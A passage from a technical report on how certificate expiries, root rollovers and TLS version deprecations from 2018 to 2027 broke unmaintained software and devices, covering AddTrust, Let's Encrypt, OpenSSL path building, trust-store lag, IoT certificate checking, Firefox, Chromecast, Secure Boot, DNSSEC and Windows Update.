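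Servers that accept old versions are harder to count, because a modern crawler and a modern server settle on a modern version even if the server also accepts older ones. DigiCert quoted SSL Pulse figures for March 2018, when 88% of 150,000 sites accepted TLS 1.0 and 85% accepted 1.1. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) covers 819,002 popular sites, of which 106 used TLS 1.0 and none used 1.1. Those 106 probably offer nothing newer. A site that accepts every version from 1.0 to 1.3 would count as TLS 1.3, so many more than 106 sites must still accept old clients.

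*Operationalising Post-Quantum TLS* (2026) examined 8,443 public configuration files for Nginx, a popular web server, and found that a significant fraction still included TLS 1.0 or 1.1. Some of those files belong to archived projects and may not be in use, so this is weak evidence about live websites.

### The lag between replacement and refusal

TLS 1.2 replaced the older versions in 2008, and the major services in the table stopped accepting them between 9½ and 18 years later. Software owners had less time than that to upgrade, because the standard took years to reach products. OpenSSL gained TLS 1.2 in 2012, and Ristic notes that most browsers had it by the end of 2013. Somebody who installed an up-to-date copy of OpenSSL at the start of 2012 and never updated it would have lost access to GitHub six years later and to Azure Storage after fourteen. Postponements also gave abandoned software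 more time, but only because other customers had asked for them.

The lag is based on a single replacement, and the pressure for that replacement built up slowly. A serious new attack could shorten the lag. TLS 1.2 is also on a different timetable, because governments have already set dates for the move to post-quantum cryptography.

### Software written in the 2020s

The removal of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 would have left almost all software from the 2020s unaffected. AWS told customers that a client built after 2014 with AWS tools, Java 8 or another modern development environment was almost certainly using TLS 1.2 already. OpenSSL has supported TLS 1.3 since 2018. Agents built on language models are newer than that, so the libraries they normally come with support both TLS 1.2 and 1.3.

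Exceptions come from other software that the program depends on. A script from 2024 may run on Windows 7 with an old .NET, or an agent may call an old command-line tool that has its own TLS library. On some company networks, a proxy decrypts all outgoing traffic for inspection and makes its own connection to the website, using the proxy's TLS version instead of the program's. An outdated proxy can therefore cut off a fully updated program. When pip began to fail on some corporate networks in April 2018, Coghlan (2018), a Python developer, suspected that their proxies were too old to support PyPI's new minimum TLS version.

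## 2020 to 2024: the expiry of the AddTrust and Let's Encrypt roots

The removal of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 barely affected software from the 2020s, but expiring root certificates broke some current cloud products along with old devices. Helme gives the usual life of a root as 20 to 25 years, so the first roots that much of the web relied on only began to expire around 2020. In theory, an expiry should cause no problems, because the CA creates a new root years ahead and software updates carry it to clients long before the old one expires. This works only if the updates arrive and clients then use the new root.

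### AddTrust, 30 May 2020

The AddTrust External CA Root dated from 2000 and later belonged to Sectigo, formerly Comodo. It expired at 10:48:38 UTC on Saturday, 30 May 2020. Sectigo's newer root, USERTrust RSA Certification Authority, dated from 2010 but took many years to reach every client, so some servers also sent a USERTrust certificate cross-signed by the AddTrust root. Clients that already had the USERTrust root could ignore this certificate.

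Mainstream browsers ignored the expired cross-sign. Andrew Ayer's *Fixing the Breakage from the AddTrust External CA Root Expiration* (2020), published the day the root expired, explains why other programs failed. Those using the OpenSSL 1.0.x or GnuTLS libraries followed the cross-sign to AddTrust even if they already had USERTrust, then rejected the website because AddTrust had expired. Carnegie Mellon University's *AddTrust External CA Root Expired May 30, 2020* adds two other causes. A client might be too old to have USERTrust, or somebody might have set it to trust AddTrust explicitly and ignore the system's list of trusted roots.

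According to UCLA's *ADDTrust External CA Root Expiration in 2020*, a device that received security updates after mid-2015 should have had the newer root. The library fault also affected more recent machines. Ayer notes that the download program curl still used OpenSSL 1.0.x in Debian Stretch, a 2017 version of Linux, and that APT, which installs software updates on Debian and Ubuntu, used GnuTLS.

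Most of the trouble was therefore in connections between machines. The University of Toronto (2020) warned three days ahead that servers looking up accounts in a central directory might lose their connection, though its websites would probably be fine. Sophos pointed to automatic updaters and licence checks, which people rarely think of as web clients. *AddTrust External CA Root expiration causing SSL certificate verification failures*, a notice from the hosting company Engine Yard, explained to customers why their applications could not connect. Some people did see failures in a browser. One reader of Ayer's post had a 2014 MacBook Air, never updated, that could no longer open university websites.

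Nobody seems to have counted the failures. Sectigo's *May 30 AddTrust Root Expiration Explained* mentions a small minority of users, though Sectigo had an interest in reporting a small figure. Vumetric's *Had a bad weekend?* (2020) reports thousands of affected websites and services. All Global News' *Let's Encrypt Root Certificate Expired*, an unsigned article, lists Stripe, Red Hat and Roku among the companies with outages but gives no details.

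The owner of a client with the library fault could fix it by deleting the expired root, because the program would then build a chain to the USERTrust root. On Red Hat's Linux systems this fixed OpenSSL but not the download program wget, which read its roots from a separate file. Server operators could also fix the problem by no longer sending the cross-signed certificate. SSLMate had begun giving its customers a chain without it more than a year before AddTrust expired. Its certificates lasted no more than a year, so ordinary renewals had replaced every old chain by then.

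Sectigo offered clients that lacked USERTrust another cross-sign, from a root called AAA Certificate Services that expires in 2028. An old client that still relies on that root will have the same problem then.

### Why Let's Encrypt borrowed an older root

Let's Encrypt, run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), opened in 2015 with a root that no device had yet, ISRG Root X1. Getting it onto devices would have taken years, because Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and others each had to accept it into their trust stores, and every device then had to receive it in an update. So IdenTrust, an established CA, cross-signed Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificates with a much older root, DST Root CA X3. According to Let's Encrypt, this let almost every device trust its certificates immediately. But DST Root CA X3 was due to expire on 30 September 2021, and clients needed ISRG Root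 X1 by then.

Let's Encrypt meant to move to its own root, ISRG Root X1, well before that date. Helme wrote about the planned switch in April 2019, but Let's Encrypt postponed it. In September 2020 it postponed the switch again, to 11 January 2021, because too few Android devices had the root, which had been available for almost five years. Android versions before 7.1.1 did not include it, and many phones running them would never get another update. Let's Encrypt later dropped the January date too.

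### A cross-sign that outlived its root

Aas and Gable announced the alternative in *Extending Android Device Compatibility for Let's Encrypt Certificates*. IdenTrust would use DST Root CA X3 to sign ISRG Root X1 itself, and this cross-sign would remain valid for years after DST Root CA X3 expired. This would help only old Android phones, because Android deliberately ignores a trusted root's end date.

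Old Android phones had never received ISRG Root X1, but they still had DST Root CA X3 and would go on accepting its signatures. Let's Encrypt and IdenTrust asked their auditors and the organisations that run the main trust stores whether the plan broke their rules.

From 4 May 2021, Let's Encrypt gave websites a longer certificate chain by default. The intermediate certificate R3 signed the websites' own certificates. Each arrow points from a certificate to its issuer.

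- Long chain, the default: website → R3 → ISRG Root X1 (cross-signed) → DST Root CA X3
- Short chain, on request: website → R3 → ISRG Root X1 (in the client's trust store)

The long chain kept Android 4.0 to 7.1.0 working but would fail in OpenSSL 1.0.x once DST Root CA X3 expired. Let's Encrypt told website owners this months in advance and said that the long chain would do the most good for the most people. It expected the OpenSSL problem to affect mainly connected devices whose makers had stopped sending updates. A website that served such devices could ask for the short chain if its ACME program had that option, but old Android phones would then reject its certificate.

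### How OpenSSL 1.0.2 took the wrong path

ISRG Root X1 now existed as two certificates with the same name and the same key. One was self-signed, and up-to-date trust stores contained it. The other was the cross-sign, which led on to DST Root CA X3. A client that had the self-signed version could stop there. OpenSSL explained in a notice why its own version 1.0.2 did not:

1. The server sends the website's certificate, R3 and the cross-signed ISRG Root X1.
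2. The client starts with the website's certificate and looks for its issuer, R3. It finds R3 among the certificates that the server sent.
3. It looks for the issuer of R3, which is ISRG Root X1. Version 1.0.2 prefers what the server sent, so it picks the cross-signed certificate, although the self-signed one is in its trust store.
4. The issuer of the cross-signed certificate is DST Root CA X3. The server did not send that, but the client's trust store still contains it. The chain now ends at a root the client knows.
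5. The client checks the dates, finds that DST Root CA X3 has expired and rejects the connection. It does not go back to step 3 to try the self-signed certificate.

OpenSSL 1.1.0 had fixed this more than four years before Let's Encrypt's warning. It looks in the trust store first, so in step 3 it finds the self-signed certificate and completes the chain. LibreSSL before version 3.2.0 and GnuTLS before 3.6.14 had the same fault, according to Let's Encrypt. The certificate checks built into Windows and macOS did not have it, nor did browsers in general.

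*Implementing X.509 Path Validation for Python* (2024), a slide deck from the Open Source Cryptography Workshop, credits a more general rule to Ryan Sleevi, a Google engineer who had analysed the AddTrust failures. The rule is that a client should search for a chain and apply every reason for rejection during the search. A program that builds one complete chain and only then tests it may never find a valid one.

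OpenSSL offered three workarounds. The client's owner could delete DST Root CA X3 from the trust store, and add ISRG Root X1 if it was missing. The only drawback was that somebody had to do this on every machine. The client's programs could instead turn on the "trusted_first" option, which makes version 1.0.2 search in the better order. Most applications did not let users set it, so a programmer usually had to change the code. The next release of 1.0.2 would let people compile the library with the option on by default, but OpenSSL supplied that release only to paying customers.

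The remaining workaround was for the website's operator to send the short chain, the only fix that needed nobody to act on the client's side. An unattended machine with OpenSSL 1.0.2 therefore depended on each website's choice of chain, unless an automatic update removed the expired root.

### Two expiries in September 2021

R3 also existed in two versions. Before May 2021, websites received the version signed by DST Root CA X3. That version expired about nineteen hours before the root did. Helme, who followed both expiries as they happened, found they caused different problems.

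| | 29 September, 19:21:40 UTC | 30 September, 14:01:15 UTC |
|---|---|---|
| What expired | The older version of R3 | DST Root CA X3 |
| Main cause of failures | Servers still sent the older R3 | Clients lacked ISRG Root X1 or took the wrong path |
| Who could repair it | The server's operator | Usually the client's owner |
| Companies and products on Helme's list | Fortinet, Cisco Umbrella, Palo Alto, Monday.com, OPNsense and others | OVH, Shopify, Xero, Heroku, Netlify, Cloudflare, AWS, DigitalOcean, Wikimedia and others |

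When the old R3 intermediate expired on 29 September, many servers were still using it with a new certificate. This should not have happened, because Let's Encrypt certificates lasted 90 days. Every certificate from before 4 May had expired by 2 August, and its replacement came with the new R3. Helme could only partly explain the mismatch. Microsoft's web server IIS kept using the expired R3 until somebody restarted it. Aas and Gable had warned developers of ACME programs not to reuse an intermediate already on the disk or write one into their code, and programs that did either may account for some of the other cases.

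Visitors to these websites saw an error about an expired certificate, and some complained to organisations whose own certificate was still valid. The latest versions of iOS and macOS failed too, because the fault was in what the server sent. Visitors may therefore be unable to connect to a website run by an unattended agent even if its renewal program fetches every new certificate on time.

The repair was easy for those who knew about it. Most organisations renewed the certificate and installed the intermediate that came with it. So many did this at once that Let's Encrypt took longer than usual to issue certificates.

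The next day, the first widely reported problem was in Google Cloud's monitoring service, which showed every server with a Let's Encrypt certificate as down. Then Microsoft's Azure Application Gateway, which passes visitors' requests on to customers' servers, stopped connecting to servers that used Let's Encrypt. Google and Microsoft maintain these products, so the cause was not neglect in the ordinary sense. Helme attributes most of the failures on 30 September to outdated software, mainly OpenSSL, and even a well-run service can easily contain an old copy of a library. Fixes ranged from a software update to new firmware or a new operating system.

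Old devices failed as Let's Encrypt had predicted. *Let's Encrypt certificate issue on older devices*, a notice from the hosting company Fornex, lists affected systems including macOS before 10.12.1 and Windows XP and Windows 7 machines that had not renewed their roots automatically.

Helme's list shows how widely the trouble spread, but it is weak evidence about any single company. SecurityWeek's *Expired Let's Encrypt Root Certificate Causes Problems for Many Companies* reports that not all of the listed companies had confirmed a problem, and that some of the trouble seemed to come from other firms' services. Many of the listed companies restored their services quickly.

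Böck (2021), in *Expiration of DST Root CA causes problems with Let's Encrypt certificates*, blames the problems on software bugs and badly configured servers, not on Let's Encrypt. That is fair for the stale intermediates. It's less clear for OpenSSL 1.0.x, since Let's Encrypt knew that its default chain would fail there and chose it anyway to keep a larger number of phones working. Böck also notes that many of the path-building faults had come to light when the AddTrust root expired sixteen months earlier, and that a good number of them had not been fixed.

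### The end of the Android exception in 2024

The cross-sign for old Android phones ran until 30 September 2024, exactly three years after the root that signed it expired. Let's Encrypt (2023) decided not to seek another cross-sign. The share of Android devices that trusted ISRG Root X1 had risen from 66% to 93.9%, so about 6% would lose access to websites that used Let's Encrypt unless their owners found a workaround.

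Let's Encrypt stopped supplying the long chain by default on 8 February 2024 and stopped supplying it at all on 6 June. A phone that depended on the long chain therefore lost access to websites one by one from February onwards, as each site renewed its certificate. Because the certificates lasted 90 days, the chain had disappeared from nearly all websites by early September. Let's Encrypt warned that any site still sending it after the expiry might have problems.

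Owners of old phones could install Firefox, which has its own trust store. App developers could include ISRG Root X1 in their apps, according to an answer in *Support for Android 7 and older from Oct 2024* on Let's Encrypt's forum. Website operators could switch to a different CA. One operator, writing in *Questions regarding "Shortening the Let's Encrypt Chain of Trust"*, was choosing between switching and dropping support for Android 7. Cloudflare's *Let's Encrypt chain update* announced that the company would move the certificates it managed to another CA, except where customers had specifically chosen Let's Encrypt. An unmaintained phone could therefore still reach many websites because Cloudflare had changed their CA, without any change to the phone itself.

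There seems to be no public account of the 2024 expiry like Helme's account of the 2021 one. Let's Encrypt had predicted that the day would be a "non-event", because phones would have lost access gradually over the previous months. The lack of reports is consistent with this prediction, but it may also be because owners of ten-year-old phones have few places to report a fault.

The withdrawal also helped some old software. OpenSSL 1.0.x had failed only because the long chain led it to an expired root. Once websites sent the short chain, a client with ISRG Root X1 in its trust store should have been able to connect again without being changed. In the table below, the middle column comes from Let's Encrypt's compatibility table, and the last column follows from how each client handles the short chain.

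| Client | Default long chain, after 30 September 2021 | Short chain only, after 30 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Android 7.1.1 and later | Works | Works |
| Android 4.0 to 7.1.0 | Works | Fails |
| Android before 4.0 | Fails | Fails |
| OpenSSL 1.1.0 and later, with ISRG Root X1 | Works | Works |
| OpenSSL 1.0.x, with ISRG Root X1 | Fails | Works |
| Any OpenSSL without ISRG Root X1 | Fails | Fails |

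An abandoned machine that lost access to thousands of websites in 2021 may have regained it in 2024, at least until Let's Encrypt began moving to newer roots.

### Where trust stores live and how stale they get

In both expiries, clients on the same operating system could fare differently because they took their roots from different places. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) covers 619 versions of ten providers' trust stores, some going back to 2000, and nineteen common TLS libraries. Only three of the libraries, from Mozilla, Node.js and Java, came with a list of roots. The others used the operating system's list or one the programmer chose.

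| Location | How a new root gets there |
|---|---|
| Windows | Microsoft sends a list of roots separately from other updates |
| macOS, iOS and older Android | With updates to the operating system |
| Linux | In a package, usually called ca-certificates, based on Mozilla's list |
| Firefox, and Chrome on most systems since the early 2020s | With the browser |
| Java | With a new release of Java, in a file of its own |
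| Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser | With a new release of Node.js |
| Python's certifi package, which the popular requests library uses | With a new version of certifi |
| Container image, a program packaged with the files it needs | When somebody rebuilds the image |

A container keeps the trust store from when its image was built, so a program in an old image can fail even on a host that installs every patch.

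Nearly all of these lists descend from three, kept by Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. Java's is independent, but Ma and colleagues traced none of the 200 most common web clients to it. Every copy of Mozilla's list lags behind it to some extent. Ma and colleagues measured the average lag in Mozilla versions, counting only those that changed the roots for TLS. Alpine Linux, which many containers use, was 0.73 versions behind, Debian and Ubuntu 1.96, Node.js 2.1, Android 3.22 and Amazon Linux 4.83. In some cases the lag was almost two years. Amazon Linux and Android were months out of date even on the day they published an update.

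These figures describe the updates suppliers offered, and an owner who installs none of them falls further behind every year. But a lag of a year or two rarely stops a program, because an older CA usually cross-signs a new one for much longer than that. Let's Encrypt's cross-sign lasted six years, and nine on old Android phones. The machines at risk are those whose list of trusted roots stopped changing before the replacement root came out.

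A stale list also keeps trusting roots that others have removed. Mozilla removed the French CA Certinomis in July 2019 over misconduct, and Amazon Linux did so 630 days later. This is a security problem, but it doesn't stop anything from working.

Updates can break working connections. Firefox began to withdraw trust from Symantec, once the largest CA, in late 2018. In 2020 Mozilla changed its list of trusted roots to accept certificates from twelve Symantec roots only if they were issued before a certain date. Debian's and Ubuntu's lists could only include or exclude a whole root, so a few days later the two distributions removed eleven of the twelve. On machines that installed updates automatically, but not on neglected ones, this broke programs that still needed those roots, including NuGet, the package manager for Microsoft's .NET. After many complaints, Debian put the roots back.

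Node.js developers had run into the fault in OpenSSL's path building before either root expired. After Mozilla dropped a root from its list, they restored it to Node.js's list because some certificate chains would not work without it.

### Devices that do not check certificates

Consumer devices such as cameras and smart plugs seldom let the owner see or change their trust stores. *IoTLS* (Paracha, Dubois and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to examine those stores from outside. The researchers intercepted a device's connection and presented a fake root with the name of a real one. A device that had the real root would report a bad signature, while one that did not would report an unknown CA. By comparing the two errors, the researchers could test a device for one root after another.

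*How effective is HTTPS/TLS usage in the consumer IoT ecosystem?* (2022), Paracha's summary for APNIC, reports that the method worked on eight of the 24 devices the researchers could try it on. All eight trusted at least one CA that browser makers had expelled for misbehaviour. One still had roots that other platforms had started dropping in 2013. Its root list had evidently gone years without proper maintenance, even though the researchers had accepted updates whenever a device's app prompted them to.

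Other devices did not always check certificates against a trust store. In March 2021, Paracha and colleagues offered 32 devices invalid certificates, and 11 accepted at least one kind. Seven of them, including a doorbell, two cameras, a coffee machine and a television, accepted a self-signed certificate that anybody could have made, and four of those seven did so for every server they contacted. The remaining four of the 11 were Amazon products that checked the certificate chain, but each had one server for which it did not check that the certificate belonged to that server.

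The study did not test expired certificates. But a device that accepts a stranger's self-signed certificate is unlikely to enforce expiry dates, so the expiry of a root would probably not have stopped it. It goes on connecting indefinitely when it should refuse, and its owner may mistake this for reliability. Only one of the manufacturers confirmed that it had fixed the fault.

Newer tests have found the same weakness. Jin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic*, found that 23 of 40 devices sold in China checked certificates improperly. Mandalari, in *Still Smart, Still Insecure*, reports that half of the devices in a small test, including a Google Chromecast, accepted forged certificates, while three brands of light bulb refused them. The three studies tested different products in different ways, so their figures don't show whether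 certificate checking is getting better or worse.

*IoTLS 2.0* (2026) repeated the 2021 analysis on 22 comparable devices and found that 9.1% still accepted outdated versions of TLS, down from 45%.

Device makers also change the libraries they use. *Behind the Scenes* (Dong, Shu and colleagues, 2023) compared how devices from many makers open TLS connections, and found widespread use of heavily customised libraries that matched no known version of any standard one. Let's Encrypt could tell website owners in advance that OpenSSL 1.0.x would fail and that 1.1.0 would not, but the owner of a camera with a customised library may have no way to find out whether it will fail before the root expires.

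## 2019 to 2027: expired keys inside products and update services

The roots that expired in 2020 and 2021 belonged to CAs that served much of the web, so thousands of operators faced the same dates. Many makers also run a small certificate system of their own, building a root into a product so that the product can check whether add-ons, accessories or updates are genuine. Outsiders seldom know when these certificates expire, and normally only the maker can replace them. The maker also decides whether the product fails open or closed when a certificate expires, but at Mozilla in 2019 the people in charge of the certificate were wrong about which would happen.

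### Firefox add-ons, May 2019

Add-ons are small programs that give a browser extra features, such as ad blocking. Firefox has required Mozilla's signature on them since 2015, because malicious add-ons had become a serious problem. Mozilla signed each add-on with a separate certificate, but nearly all of those certificates depended on one intermediate certificate, which was signed by a root certificate built into Firefox. The intermediate certificate expired just after 01:00 UTC on 4 May 2019. Firefox then treated the add-ons' signatures as invalid, and most add-ons stopped working for millions of people.

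Firefox add-ons stopped working at different times for different users, because each browser rechecks its add-ons about every 24 hours on its own schedule. Mozilla quickly sent out a temporary change that suppressed the recheck, so add-ons kept working in browsers that had not yet run the check.

*Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), by Eric Rescorla, then Firefox's chief technical officer, describes the full repair. Mozilla issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and key as the expired one, because re-signing more than 15,000 add-ons would have taken too long and users would have had to replace many of them by hand. Firefox, unlike OpenSSL 1.0.2, tries every certificate chain it can find, so browsers that received the new intermediate accepted the old add-ons unchanged.

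The root's private key was in a device kept offline, and an engineer had to drive to the device to use it. Mozilla began sending out the new certificate less than nine hours after it noticed the problem, and most users had it six to twelve hours later. Mozilla sent it through a system normally used for experiments on users' browsers. That system did not reach Firefox for Android, people who had opted out of experiments, or those behind proxies that inspect encrypted traffic. Most of them could get the certificate in a new version of Firefox. For very old copies that the experiment system could not reach, Mozilla could only advise owners to update. Some people also lost data that their add-ons had stored.

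According to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019), Mozilla knew when the intermediate certificate would expire, had already generated a replacement and planned to deploy it. The teams that signed add-ons saw no urgency because they believed that Firefox ignored the dates of signing certificates. After an earlier outage, developers had stopped Firefox from checking the dates of each add-on's own certificate, but it still checked those of the intermediate certificate. The testers did not know they needed to test for an expired intermediate.

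Saint-Andre and Miller also asked whether Firefox should ignore a certificate's expiry if the certificate was valid when Mozilla signed the add-on. Under that rule, an expired certificate would prevent Mozilla from signing new add-ons but would not affect installed ones. They recommended setting the clocks of test machines forward to find such failures early, and warned that the new intermediate certificate would expire in 2025.

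### The Firefox root that expired in March 2025

On 14 March 2025 the root certificate that Firefox used to verify add-ons and other signed content expired. This time the replacement was already in Firefox 128, released in July 2024, and in version 115.13 of the extended support release, which Mozilla still maintained for Windows 7 and older Macs. Anyone who had updated in the previous eight months should have noticed nothing. But five days after the expiry, in an update to *Root certificate will expire on 14 March*, Mozilla reported a fault that broke some older extensions even in up-to-date browsers. It promised fixes.

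Mozilla's *Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate expiration* lists what older versions would lose:

- Firefox would disable the installed add-ons.
- Films and music with copy protection might stop playing.
- Lists of harmful add-ons and revoked certificates would no longer update.
- Warnings about stolen passwords might stop.
- The browser would no longer receive the intermediate certificates that Mozilla supplies in advance.

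The browser would still open web pages. The same expiry therefore made Firefox fail closed for add-ons and fail open for some of its protections. An old version rejects an ad blocker that worked the day before, but keeps browsing with an outdated list of revoked certificates. Losing the supplied intermediate certificates could also cause trouble later, because they help Firefox open websites whose servers don't send their own.

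One reader of Mozilla's blog said their organisation still used Firefox 51, from 2017, to run several applications with an add-on and plugins built for that version. Another reader suggested moving to the extended support release of Firefox 52, which has a setting that turns the signature check off. Mozilla offered that setting only in some editions, so people with an ordinary copy could not disable the check.

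### Google's older Chromecasts, March 2025

A Chromecast is a small device that plays video or sound from a phone on a television or loudspeaker. On 9 March 2025, the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio stopped working with Google's apps, which reported an "untrusted device". Bitdefender's *Chromecast chaos* (2025) traces the error to the expiry of a ten-year intermediate certificate, which had signed the certificates the devices use to prove they are genuine.

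Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away*, quoting The Register, attributes the failure to a check in Google's apps and adds that unofficial apps such as VLC still worked. Owners' reports fit this explanation better than Bitdefender's, which is that Google's servers could no longer authenticate the devices. Several owners could set up a Chromecast again after changing the date on their phone, not on the Chromecast, to a day before 9 March, though at least one of them still could not play anything.

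Google (2025) posted almost daily updates on its support forum. It began sending out new firmware on 13 March and declared the fault repaired on 17 March, eight days after the expiry. Tom Hebb, an engineer who had studied the device closely, had thought a fix might take more than a month. A Chromecast had to be connected to the internet to get the firmware. It could still download it, so the expired certificate had not blocked its updates.

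Google had also asked people not to reset their devices to factory settings. Many had already done so, and some complained that they had been following Google's own troubleshooting guide. Owners had to set up a reset Chromecast again through the app, but the app rejected the device until Google updated it. The new version reached everyone by 20 March.

### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates, June to October 2026

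Secure Boot stops a computer from running software that an attacker has planted to load before the operating system. The computer's firmware stores a list of certificates and runs a boot loader, the program that starts Windows, only if its signature is valid under one of them. Every Windows computer with Secure Boot carried the same set of Microsoft certificates from 2011. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives their expiry dates.

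| Expired | Certificate | What its key signed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2026 | Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | Changes to the firmware's lists of allowed and forbidden software |
| 27 June 2026 | Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | Other makers' boot loaders, and the firmware on add-in cards |
| 19 October 2026 | Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | The Windows boot loader |

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) states that a computer without the replacement certificates issued in 2023 will start normally, run its programs and install ordinary Windows updates. It still checks signatures at startup and accepts the boot loader already on its disk. But it can no longer receive new boot loaders from Microsoft, additions to the list of forbidden software, or fixes for weaknesses in the early stages of startup. BitLocker, which encrypts the disk, may also miss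 some protections.

Hicks (2025) confirmed in a November 2026 update to *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026* that computers without the new certificates still started normally after all three old ones had expired. That update covers only the first weeks after the last expiry. A later problem is more likely to come from a new boot loader than from the expiry date, because a computer that knows only the 2011 certificates would reject a boot loader signed only with the 2023 key. A computer that never receives new boot software would not have this problem.

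Owners can still repair the fault by installing the new certificates after the old ones expire. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) called the dates "hard deadlines" in reply to a customer, but added that the installation procedure would stay the same afterwards. Most computers get the certificates automatically. Some first need new firmware, which the manufacturer may offer only for models it still supports. Microsoft also warned against turning off Secure Boot to get around the expiry.

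### The name system's root key, 2018 and 2026

Before a program can connect to a website, it asks a resolver to turn the site's name into a numerical address. A resolver is a server that looks names up in the Domain Name System (DNS), and most people use one run by their internet provider, their employer or a company such as Google. Some resolvers also check signatures on the answers, using a system called DNSSEC. Each signature leads back through a chain to one key at the top, the root's key signing key (KSK), and a resolver that checks signatures needs its own copy of that key's public half.

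Unlike a certificate, the KSK has no expiry date, but ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, replaces it on a schedule. The first key signed from July 2010 to 11 October 2018, and the second until 11 October 2026. After such a change, a resolver that knows only the old key can no longer look up any name, including names that have no signatures (Huston, 2018, *Analyzing the KSK Roll*). The failure may take up to two days to appear, because resolvers keep the old signed list of keys for that long.

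Resolvers can learn a new key automatically. ICANN publishes the key well in advance in the root's list of keys, which the current key signs, and a resolver begins to trust it after seeing it there for 30 days. According to *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* from IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root, the newest key appeared on 11 January 2025, which gave resolvers 21 months to learn it. A resolver that was switched off throughout, or that starts from an old container image, knows only the earlier key. It can't learn the new one this way now, because the list is signed with a key it doesn't trust. Downloading an update may also fail, because the machine first has to look up the update server's address.

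ICANN had planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it by a year. Some resolvers had begun to report which keys they trusted, and 6% to 8% of these trusted only the old one. The figure later rose to 20%, fell to 5% just before the change, and more than two weeks afterwards was still 4%. Yet few people lost service. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) notes that relatively few resolvers sent these reports, and the reports did not show how many people relied on each resolver.

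To estimate how many people were affected, Huston placed tests in online advertisements that reached about five million users a day. A user whose resolver has failed can't load an advertisement, so a sudden fall in a network's numbers may point to a failure. Huston found 35 networks where the number of users behind signature-checking resolvers had fallen by at least a third, but could not confirm that the key had caused each fall. One of the networks belonged to the Irish provider Eir, which had a widely reported outage. The estimated impact was 0.2% to 0.3% of internet users, below the 0.5% at which ICANN's advisers had recommended reversing the change.

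About 86% of users in these tests had at least one resolver that did not check signatures. This protected them, because a device whose first resolver fails will usually try the next. Three of the 35 networks, in Puerto Rico, Tunisia and India, seem to have restored service by turning the check off, and had not turned it back on a week later. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported "minimal disruption".

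The second change, on 11 October 2026, also caused little reported disruption. In July, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their trusted keys had the new key, close to the 2018 figure, and told administrators to check their own machines rather than assume the automatic method had worked. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of affected systems.

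The German newsletter article *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* (Domain Brief) describes two such systems. An administrator reported that mail piled up because mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older, which checked signatures themselves, could no longer look up signed domains. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key and that name lookups failed when signature checking was on. Each report is a single forum post, but both concern machines that did their own checking with old software, where failures would be expected.

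In *Key change*, Branscombe (2026) predicted that most people would not notice anything unless AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration. Such code could easily go wrong, because a program with the root key written into it never updates to a new one, and a language model drawing on examples from before 2025 could supply the old key.

ICANN plans to change the key roughly every three years from now on. In January 2027 it will revoke the key that signed until October 2026, and in March it will remove that key from the list. Neither step should affect resolvers that have the new key.

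### Windows Update, May and June 2027

Windows checks certificates to confirm that it is talking to Microsoft's real update servers. Some of those certificates expire on 17 May 2027 and others on 19 June 2027. A computer without the replacements will fail closed and, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026), stop "receiving all types of updates". The replacements come with the monthly updates, so each version of Windows needs an update from a certain month or later.

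| Windows version | Update it needs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 25H2 and later | None | None |
| Windows 11 24H2, Windows Server 2025 | September 2025 or later | 19 June 2027 |
| Other supported Windows 11 versions, Windows Server 2022, supported Windows 10 versions | July 2026 or later | 19 June 2027 |
| Windows 10 Enterprise 2019 LTSC, Windows Server 2019 and 2016 | July 2026 or later | 17 May 2027 |
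| All unsupported versions | Upgrade to a supported version | Otherwise loses access |

A supported computer that installs its updates automatically needs no attention, even if nobody has logged in for years. The expiry will cut off computers whose updates stopped too early, for example because an administrator paused them, the disk filled up or an installation kept failing. It will also cut off the unsupported versions, for which Microsoft offers no update that would preserve access.

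Computers that get their updates through Windows Server Update Services (WSUS) are exempt. WSUS lets an organisation run its own update server, which passes Microsoft's updates on to the machines on its network. The exemption helps only while that server keeps running and a person or a preset rule keeps approving the updates.

A supported computer that misses its deadline can regain access to Windows Update, according to *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026). An administrator can download the required update from the Microsoft Update Catalog, a public website, and install it by hand or through the organisation's management tools. If the computer can't open the website, the administrator can copy the file from another machine. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the computer will otherwise appear to work normally.

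### Why losing updates is a separate kind of harm

Most of the failures since 1999 stopped something on the day they happened, such as a mail server, a traffic network or a website. A computer that loses its update service may show only an error in a settings page and otherwise work as before, until the next time-based failure. When a CA moves to a new root or servers drop a version of TLS, a computer that still gets updates may receive the fix before its owner hears of the problem. A computer without updates fails and stays broken until a person repairs it.

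A maker could therefore repair a product remotely only if the expired key or wrong date had not also blocked the route for the repair. Google could still send firmware to the Chromecasts. Mozilla's 2019 repair was itself an add-on, which worked because Mozilla signed it with the new certificate. The iPhone 5 could not fetch its own repair after its rollover, and neither could old copies of pip after PyPI's cut-off. Rescorla concluded that Mozilla needed a way to push updates to users "especially" when everything else was down.

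A computer that no longer receives updates does avoid the faults they introduce, like those in Exchange and gpsd. The benefit is greatest for a machine that works alone, because a connected one still depends on servers that other people change.

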